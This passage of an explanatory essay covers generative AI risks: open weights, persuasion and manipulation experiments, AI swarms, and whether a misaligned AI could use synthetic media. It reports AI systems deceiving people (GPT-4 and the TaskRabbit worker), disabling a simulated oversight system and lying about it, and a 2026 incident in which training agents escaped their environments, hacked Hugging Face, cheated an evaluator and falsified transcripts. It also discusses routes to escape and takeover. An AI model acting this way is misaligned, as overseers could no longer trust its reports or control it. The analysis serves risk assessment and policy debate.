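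Stability AI's *Stable Safety* adds that open models let researchers and authorities look "under the hood". For example, a researcher was able to find child abuse material in Stable Diffusion's training data because the collection was public, and the collection's maintainers released a cleaned version in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same check on DALL-E 2. The evidence about misuse is lopsided for a similar reason, since anyone can count modified open models on a website, but only the provider knows what people attempt with a hosted one.

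Whether to publish a model's weights depends on what it can do. For most models the benefits probably outweigh the harm, and developers can reduce that harm by filtering the data and testing how easily others can undo the safeguards. For a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a wider margin of safety than for a hosted model, because the developer can't add protection after publishing the weights. Its co-author Z.AI releases open models itself, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. A developer in doubt can begin with hosted access, see what people try to do, and publish the weights later, although Kamachee and colleagues note that small companies and universities would find this harder to afford.

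## Do generative models make manipulation a large-scale danger?

Manipulation only works if it gets somebody to believe or do something they otherwise wouldn't have, whereas a fake nude does harm even if nobody believes it. Generative models could help a manipulator in three ways. A realistic fake can convince people that something happened. A chatbot can argue with people until they change their minds. And software can run thousands of accounts that seem human, which makes an opinion look more popular than it is.

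By 2026 chatbots were better than champion debaters at changing minds in a written conversation. There is much less evidence that anyone can use them to persuade a whole population, mainly because people first have to see the material and pay attention to it. Realism seems to matter less in politics than fears about deepfakes suggest. Swarms of AI accounts are still mostly a prediction.

### Realistic fakes

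In two large randomised experiments, people found political videos more believable than text, but the videos were hardly better at changing their opinions (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*). These results challenge an assumption behind much of the fear of deepfakes, that video persuades people far better than words do. The experiments used ordinary political videos, so they don't show what a fabricated scandal could do.

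It makes sense that people can believe something without being persuaded by it. A voter can accept that a politician said something foolish and still prefer that politician to the alternative. Realism therefore helps campaigners less than it helps fraudsters, whose victims mainly have to believe that a caller is genuine.

An early test of AI voices also found modest effects. OpenAI had more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races listen to audio clips or talk with its GPT-4o model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the AI clips shifted opinions 78 per cent as much as human-recorded clips, and conversations with the AI voice 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8 per cent and that of the AI clips was slightly negative. Voice models have improved since 2024, so the result is mostly useful as a baseline.

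### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In one trial, AI shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, against 9 for human persuaders. The trial is probably the one in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), where people took a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to succeed. Claude was more persuasive than the human partners for both right and wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, people got 55.1 per cent of the questions right, 15.1 percentage points lower than those who took the quiz alone. But few people care much about their answers to trivia questions, so they give them up easily.

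*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested whether AI models could shift political opinions, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tried to change their view. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, agreement ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than in a control group that had no such conversation.

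A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then varied one thing at a time to find out what made the models persuasive:

- Size helped a little. Ten times as much computing power in training went with about 1.6 more points of persuasion.
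- Further training after the main training often helped more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- Selecting replies helped small models. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift somebody's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o.
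- Personal information barely helped. Telling the model about the participant's views or background added 0.4 points on average.
- Facts helped most among the rhetorical strategies. Models that the researchers told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models that they simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than that simple instruction.

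The finding on personal information seems to conflict with *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of short debates. GPT-4 had access to facts such as its opponent's demographic background, and was more persuasive than a human in 64.4 per cent of the debates that did not end in a tie. But that figure compares GPT-4 with people, whereas the 0.4 points come from comparing chatbots with and without personal information, which is the better measure of what personal data adds.

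The models often got facts wrong. Across the whole study, only 81 per cent of their checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

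The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, and did not make the models more convincing. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it produced more false claims but did not persuade significantly more people.

### Chatbots against professionals

Early studies mostly compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited more skilled persuaders. Participants had unscripted chats about British policy questions with either an AI model or a person. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, and all the others competed for a top prize of £1,000.

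| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an earlier persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight paid hours of research, and a say in choosing the issues | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

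The researchers later gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, possibly by chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in these two experiments did better than the AI's average.

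The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A persuader who makes many claims quickly leaves people little time to check any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much of what a persuader said was inaccurate and whether participants felt lied to.

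They also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI model or with a canvasser from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work has found that a conversation's effect on opinion can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, so the opinion studies are a poor guide to what people will do.

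In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Most of a chatbot's effect from one conversation therefore fades, so a manipulator would have to bring people back repeatedly.

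### Does the truth have an advantage?

Whether better persuaders do more good than harm depends partly on whether people are more easily persuaded of true things than of false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated the model more positively when it argued for the conspiracy. The standard version of GPT-4o had very similar effects, so its safeguards made little difference.

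*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations with an AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to argue without facts, compared with 9 to 14 points in several other versions. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not noticeably weaken the effect, which suggests that a notice at the top of a chat window may not protect users.

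Quick feedback on whether advice was correct might protect people from manipulation. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 tricky questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. When they didn't, the unreliable adviser still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment with feedback, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones.

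Jones and colleagues had chosen two-option questions that people got right only 47 per cent of the time in a preliminary test, slightly worse than guessing, so participants often lacked the knowledge to spot bad advice. But many real decisions resemble the version without feedback. A voter seldom finds out whether a claim about immigration policy was right, and an investor may learn that advice was bad only after losing money.

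### Persuasion and manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion, which is often harmless. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call influence manipulative when it deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

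Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A control group read one-sided cards. The others talked with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive anybody. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The non-profits, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

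In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to and 8.8 per cent otherwise. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. In the finance experiments, both versions also made people more likely to switch their preferred investment and to stake their bonus on it. Gemini did less well on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference.

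The results for India differed significantly from those for Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. It is therefore risky to apply one country's results to the rest of the world, and most of the other experiments were British or American.

The two versions had similar results in the policy experiments, which suggests that removing appeals to fear and guilt would leave much of a chatbot's influence intact. A model trained never to threaten or shame anybody might still persuade people by quickly making many selective claims. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how much the selection misleads people, which is hard for a filter to judge.

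### Swarms of invented people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes software that would influence whole communities, whereas a persuasive chatbot talks to one person at a time. Its 22 co-authors include the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two of the researchers behind the 2025 persuasion study. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

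Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same text on a schedule. Platforms catch them by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. A swarm of AI-run accounts that write differently and post at irregular times would be harder to catch. It could also try thousands of wordings and spread those that got the best response.

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If a hundred strangers reach the same conclusion independently, that is some evidence for it, but a hundred accounts run by one operator are no better evidence than one account. People who can't tell the difference will give the opinion too much weight and may repeat it, adding real voices to the fake ones. This can work even if none of the accounts is particularly eloquent.

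Schroeder and colleagues also fear that swarms could drive journalists and politicians out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous. Another possible target is the data that AI models learn from. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, which suggests that the sites are meant for the software that collects training text. If that works, chatbots could repeat the network's stories to people who have never heard of it.

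They call these harms conditional and accept that better platforms, or a return to trusted news outlets, could limit them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies their definition to Africa, concludes that the components of swarms are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It separates swarms from groups of invented personas that people still largely direct. Using a chatbot to write posts for fifty made-up voters, for example, makes an old kind of campaign cheaper to run.

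### Getting people's attention

Both the warning about swarms and the doubts about it draw on the case of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so a lack of effect on votes does not mean it failed entirely.

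The figures also support a less alarming reading. If the agency's main problem was that its posts reached few people outside a small group, writing better posts, or more of them, would not have solved it. AI could help such an agency reach more people by finding receptive communities and joining them over months, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, but the experiments on persuasion do not measure this kind of advance in distribution.

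Bengio and colleagues note that it often costs more to get content in front of people than to produce it. They add that people have more to lose from changing their minds in real life than in an experiment, and that they hear competing views. Reach also limits the total effect. If, for example, a campaign got one voter in a hundred to have a conversation like those in the 2026 study, and each of them moved by 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points, falling to about 0.02 several months later. An advertisement that moved every voter by half a point would have a larger effect.

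For a chatbot to persuade people, they also have to be willing to talk to it. The 2026 conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were volunteers in paid surveys. In the 2025 study, people could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so at least some people find arguing with a chatbot interesting. Getting someone with no interest in politics to answer a stranger's message is much harder.

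Users start conversations with chatbots themselves, so a chatbot's provider already has the attention that an outside propagandist lacks. Bengio and colleagues report that 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats or use AI sales agents. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to the companies that build the most persuasive systems, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. Power could also flow to governments that put pressure on those companies.

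A bias in a popular assistant could repeatedly influence many people a little, without any realistic fake or invented person. This makes manipulation a more serious possibility than the weak record of political deepfakes suggests, although none of the experiments shows that it has happened on purpose.

### How companies classify the danger

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the same list of dangers as biological weapons. OpenAI used to include it, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just over the threshold for medium risk, although the model had been more persuasive than articles by professional writers in only three of twelve cases.

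OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in the version of 15 April 2025. The framework covers dangers that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger must also be plausible, measurable and impossible to bring about with older tools, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. The company said it would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, on investigating misuse, and on wider measures such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from.

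There is a good case for not counting manipulation as a large-scale danger. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion can kill thousands of people, and propaganda is much older than AI. But the definition counts only deaths and financial losses, so it would exclude the loss of a fair election to manipulation, however long the damage lasted. Measures for identifying the origin of content mainly address realistic fakes. They would do little about a persuasive conversation, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

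Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later, when it announced a new warning threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said the threshold built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

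Akbulut and colleagues give further reasons for testing before release. A company can observe how a model behaves before anyone is harmed, and small harms to many individuals could add up to a large one for society. But their results show that such testing is difficult, because the frequency with which the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. The threshold's wording also does not specify how much change is "substantial" or how a laboratory result would translate into severe harm outside the laboratory.

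Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to, and that the voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Experimenters cannot deliberately cause significant harm to test whether a model is capable of it, so they have to use milder substitutes, such as the loss of a few pence from a participant's bonus.

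OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU code, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company divides each of the other three into tiers according to what a model can do, but sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

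Research on distribution supports part of that argument. A laboratory can measure how persuasive a model's arguments are, but an influence campaign also needs accounts, an audience and time, which can be observed only once people use the model. But monitoring gives the company no evidence to act on before release, and without tiers outsiders can't tell what result would make it hold a model back.

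OpenAI monitors only its own services, and Google's threshold covers only Google's most advanced models, so neither approach would catch the small open model that researchers made about as persuasive as a leading hosted one in 2025 experiments.

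## Could an AI system acting against its operators use synthetic media?

An AI system might deceive people in pursuit of something its operators never wanted, although most accounts of AI manipulation concern a person or company doing the manipulating. Training that left the system with the wrong goal would be enough, without consciousness or malice. Synthetic media would probably be useful to such a system, but how useful is less clear. In the best-documented case of AI agents defying their operators, in the summer of 2026, the agents gained access through software.

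### Why a program might imitate a person

Software has no body, so to move equipment, sign a lease or open a bank account, it needs a person to act for it, or an online account that others take for a person's. It could get help by imitating someone trusted, since an employee who hears the boss's voice may do what the boss asks. Generative models now clone voices and faces well enough to fool many people, so synthetic media would widen what an uncontrolled system could do.

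Each step is plausible, but an AI could often get help without imitating anyone. People work for strangers if the pay is good, so a system with money could hire a freelancer under any name. It might also find willing helpers, whom it wouldn't need a deepfake to persuade. Bengio and colleagues note that as people become emotionally attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. Gausen, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that people become most attached to AI that seeks a relationship with them moderately rather than intensely.

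A fake identity may matter most when a company runs routine checks on who its customers are. An AI system trying to copy itself to new machines would need to rent or steal computers. Bengio and colleagues report, based on evidence from before December 2025, that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud computing. Some identity checks require a live picture of the applicant's face, so better deepfakes could make them easier to pass.

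### Bostrom, Dennett and the open letter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before deepfakes existed. Bostrom listed "superpowers", abilities far exceeding those of the rest of civilisation combined, that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter, includes social manipulation, which the system could use to escape human control and win support. Bostrom's example was an AI that persuades the people guarding it to let it out, which would take a convincing argument or lie but not necessarily synthetic media.

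In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett treated false identity as the central danger. Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*). Dennett's argument was mostly political. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and Dennett feared that powerful people, companies and governments would use counterfeit people to capture our attention and exploit our fears, and that we would end up "acquiescing to our own subjugation" (quoted in Wadler 2023, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*).

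In that scenario humans still control the machines. But Dennett also thought that people could lose control of these systems because, unlike bombs, they can reproduce. Users would help copy and spread whichever versions manipulated them best, so no system would need a secret plan. Dennett argued that this could happen but gave no evidence that it was happening. The philosopher Eric Schliesser called the essay "alarmist" in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), and the harms from synthetic media so far have been far smaller than the essay's language suggests.

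A 2024 open letter calling for laws covering the whole deepfake supply chain said that the ability to imitate humans compounds AI's impact. This implies that being mistaken for someone people trust could help a highly capable system more than one that can do very little.

### Lying without a fake face

AI systems have already lied to people to complete a task. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could act on its own. In one test, the model asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

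The researchers had set the task, and one of them gave the model hints and operated the website for it. People often cite this as an AI escaping its limits, which overstates what the model did. But the exercise did show that a short text message can be enough to deceive someone. The model didn't imitate a particular person, and the worker never saw a picture or heard a voice.

Bengio and colleagues describe later examples. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. An AI playing a game told another player it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. In another experiment with 108 participants, AI systems raised people's error rate in a realistic work task by 40 percentage points. Gausen also reports that AI systems beat humans at deception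 in her institute's studies.

The work-task result may be the most relevant to an uncontrolled system inside a company. People already trust an AI assistant they use every day, so it could mislead them under its own name. An operator who worried only about faked phone calls would miss this risk.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their restricted environments. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, describes what they did. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers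 share AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* puts the number of attackers at about 1,200, perhaps because it doesn't separate the agents that communicated from those that attacked.

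According to Social Europe, between 30 and 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, and the agents found a way to cheat. They wrongly assumed that a scorer would read their reasoning transcripts and mark them down for cheating. So they broke into Hugging Face, which held other agents' evaluations, to find out how the scorer worked, and they falsified their own transcripts. A minority of agents refused to take part, giving ethical reasons. OpenAI discovered all this only after more than two months, and largely by accident.

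The agents therefore did try to deceive, although their main target was a scorer that didn't exist. False transcripts could also have misled the staff who read them. But the UN panel's summary describes no attempt to impersonate a particular person and no fake voice or picture. The agents got into Hugging Face with stolen or compromised credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. They didn't need to convince anyone that they were a colleague to do this.

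Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel's broad definition covers any case in which people cannot reliably direct or stop a system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The agents clearly escaped OpenAI's direction for a time, but OpenAI stopped them, so the incident falls well short of the stricter definition.

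### Engineering failure or warning

Sceptics think bad engineering explains most of the agents' behaviour. The Breakthrough Journal essay points out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards it uses in its commercial products, put the agents in a poorly secured environment, and given them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets. Training had also rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and presents human misuse of AI as the greater concern.

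The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a similar conclusion in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). He blames companies for training models to maximise narrow scores, which encourages cheating and overconfidence, and sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. One agent justified its unauthorised activity partly with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", which seems closer to cheating on a task than to seeking power.

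The word "rogue" can also draw attention away from the company's responsibility. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour risk helping the company defend itself. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are examining the incident, and they need to know what managers decided.

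The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts much of this. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation. But it adds the graver concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

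The two sides disagree less about what happened than about how easily developers can fix it. Both accept that training rewarded cheating and concealment. If a more secure test environment and better scoring would fix the problem, the sceptics are right that this was an ordinary, if spectacular, failure. The panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, gives a reason for doubt. Greater ability helps a system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge, but it makes a system with a bad goal more effective at reaching that goal.

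The panel gives no probability for severe loss of control. Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, goes much further, arguing in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The podcast 80,000 Hours summarises the view that the Hugging Face attack unfolded nearly as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

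That exception matters for synthetic media because an agent trying to get a high score from a computer has little reason to telephone anybody. It would have a reason if a person had to approve something it needed, such as a payment or a change to a server. Christiano lists politics and persuasion among the advantages that AI systems would have in a conflict with people, along with hacking, robots and new weapons. The 2026 incident is therefore evidence that agents will deceive to protect a score, but weak evidence about whether they would impersonate people.

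### Would impersonation add much?

Bostrom listed hacking as well as manipulation among the ways an AI could escape, and the 2026 agents used hacking. For a program, this has advantages over calling people. An agent can try thousands of attacks without talking to anyone, while a person who hears an odd voice on the phone may become suspicious and report the call.

Impersonation adds more to an AI agent's chance of breaking into a company when the company's software is more secure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting in through software alone and a 50 per cent chance through impersonation, and that one attempt doesn't affect the other. If it tries both, it has a 95 per cent chance, so impersonation adds 5 percentage points. If the company repairs its software until that route works only 10 per cent of the time, trying both gives a 55 per cent chance,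 and impersonation adds 45 points. Companies use AI to find and repair software flaws, so people could gradually become the easier target.

Gaining access is also only part of the problem for an uncontrolled system, which would then have to keep running while people tried to shut it down. It would still need planning and computing power, which a cloned voice can't replace, just as the hackers who used fake calls still needed malware.

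Bengio and colleagues list three things a loss of control would require: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that provides the opportunity. Synthetic media add to a system's capabilities, but they don't give it a harmful goal or a connection to the outside world. The danger would be greatest from an agent that had a harmful goal, internet access, and permission to contact people or open accounts, and businesses increasingly want agents with that kind of access.

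### Telling people from programs

Some defences would work against both criminals and uncontrolled AI systems, because both benefit from hiding who is really acting. Dennett, using measures against counterfeit money as a model, wanted the law to punish people who make counterfeit people or pass them on, and technical marks to reveal them, like the patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes. The threat of prison could deter an AI system's developers, though not the system itself. The marks are less reliable, since Bengio and colleagues report that skilled actors can remove watermarks, especially from the output of open-weight models.

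An agent identifier works more like a number plate. The company that runs an agent registers it, and the agent presents a digitally signed label whenever it contacts a website or another agent. The website can check the signature, refuse unlabelled agents, and report abuse to whoever is responsible. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Traceable Identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

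Identifiers are most useful for tracing agents whose operators want to behave responsibly. An escaped agent could leave its identifier off or steal another agent's, much as the 2026 agents used credentials that weren't theirs. Leaving it off would hinder the agent only if websites could recognise programs without identifiers, which is hard when a program imitates a person well.

This is why some people also propose credentials that prove a user is human. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person and gives each person no more than one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website receives a different code for the holder, so it can stop the same person from opening a second account but can't track them across other websites.

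The credentials would be a better defence against swarms than against a single agent. Creating a thousand fake voters would require a thousand people's credentials, whereas an escaped agent might need only one, which it could steal, buy or borrow from a sympathiser. The credentials also would not help an employee who receives a call from a fake finance chief, because they show that a human is there but do not identify the person.

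Both measures reduce privacy. An identifier that leads to an agent's user could reveal what that person reads, buys or asks about, unless the registry releases names only after a legal request. The issuer of personhood credentials knows who has applied, and a badly designed system would also let it work out where they use them. That would be dangerous for a dissident or for someone seeking help with an abusive partner. People without identity papers could lose access to ordinary services, and a website that required proof of humanity for everything would make anonymous reading harder.

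Biometric checks avoid the need for identity documents but raise other worries. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to make sure nobody registers twice. Kenya suspended it in 2023, and Spain's data-protection agency ordered it to stop collecting personal data there in 2024. Unlike a password, an iris can't be changed after a leak.

An older precaution against impersonation of a known person intrudes much less on privacy. An employee who gets an unusual request on a call can hang up and call the supposed caller on a number the company already has, and a second person can approve large payments. These checks work whether a criminal or an AI system made the call, provided that the attacker hasn't also taken over the phone line or the second person's account.

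## Can the loss of trust in evidence add up to a catastrophe?

An employee can expose a caller posing as their boss by calling the boss back, but someone who doubts a video of a bombed hospital or a resigning president has to rely on reporters, courts and officials to check it. Some researchers fear that synthetic media will erode trust in these institutions until a society can no longer cope with an emergency. Experiments show that liars can benefit from doubt about evidence, and there is some evidence that distrust makes emergencies worse. But the argument also depends on fakes causing much of that distrust, and there is little evidence that they have.

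### Sudden and gradual collapse

Writers on existential risk usually picture one terrible event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which existential risk from AI comes from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". These disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The trigger can be modest, because a weakened society may not survive a shock it would once have absorbed. Greenhouse gases build up in a similar way, with individually trivial emissions adding up to a significant total.

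Small harms don't necessarily add up to a catastrophe, because societies also recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fakes lower a country's level of trust by 2 points a year, and that each year the country regains a tenth of the trust it has lost. The loss never exceeds 20 points, because at that level the recovery equals the damage. If the country regains only a twentieth, perhaps because people have stopped trusting fact-checkers too, the loss grows toward 40 points. A society that breaks down after losing 30 points would never reach that level with the faster recovery, but would reach it in about 27 years with the slower one.

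The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if harms worsen one another or weaken a society's ability to repair itself. Kasirzadeh argues that AI harms would do both, but doesn't estimate the breaking point and treats finding early warning signs as an open problem.

### A collapse in 2040

To illustrate the hypothesis, Kasirzadeh describes an imaginary collapse in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is real.

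Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. The earlier deepfakes and disinformation matter most at this point, because the social divisions they deepened make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may not recover.

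Fakes matter in this scenario because they make recovery harder. They do not start the collapse or cause most of the damage, since the attack, the crash and the mass unemployment would all happen without them. This is a more modest role than the phrase "existential risk from deepfakes" suggests.

One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence for permanent collapse because supply chains and economies largely recovered. Grey and Segerie, who list the erosion of shared knowledge among accumulative risks, mention an argument that the chance of a collapse without any recovery is extremely low. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis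 that is easier to defend, in which small harms add up to a catastrophe that people eventually recover from.

### Making other disasters more likely

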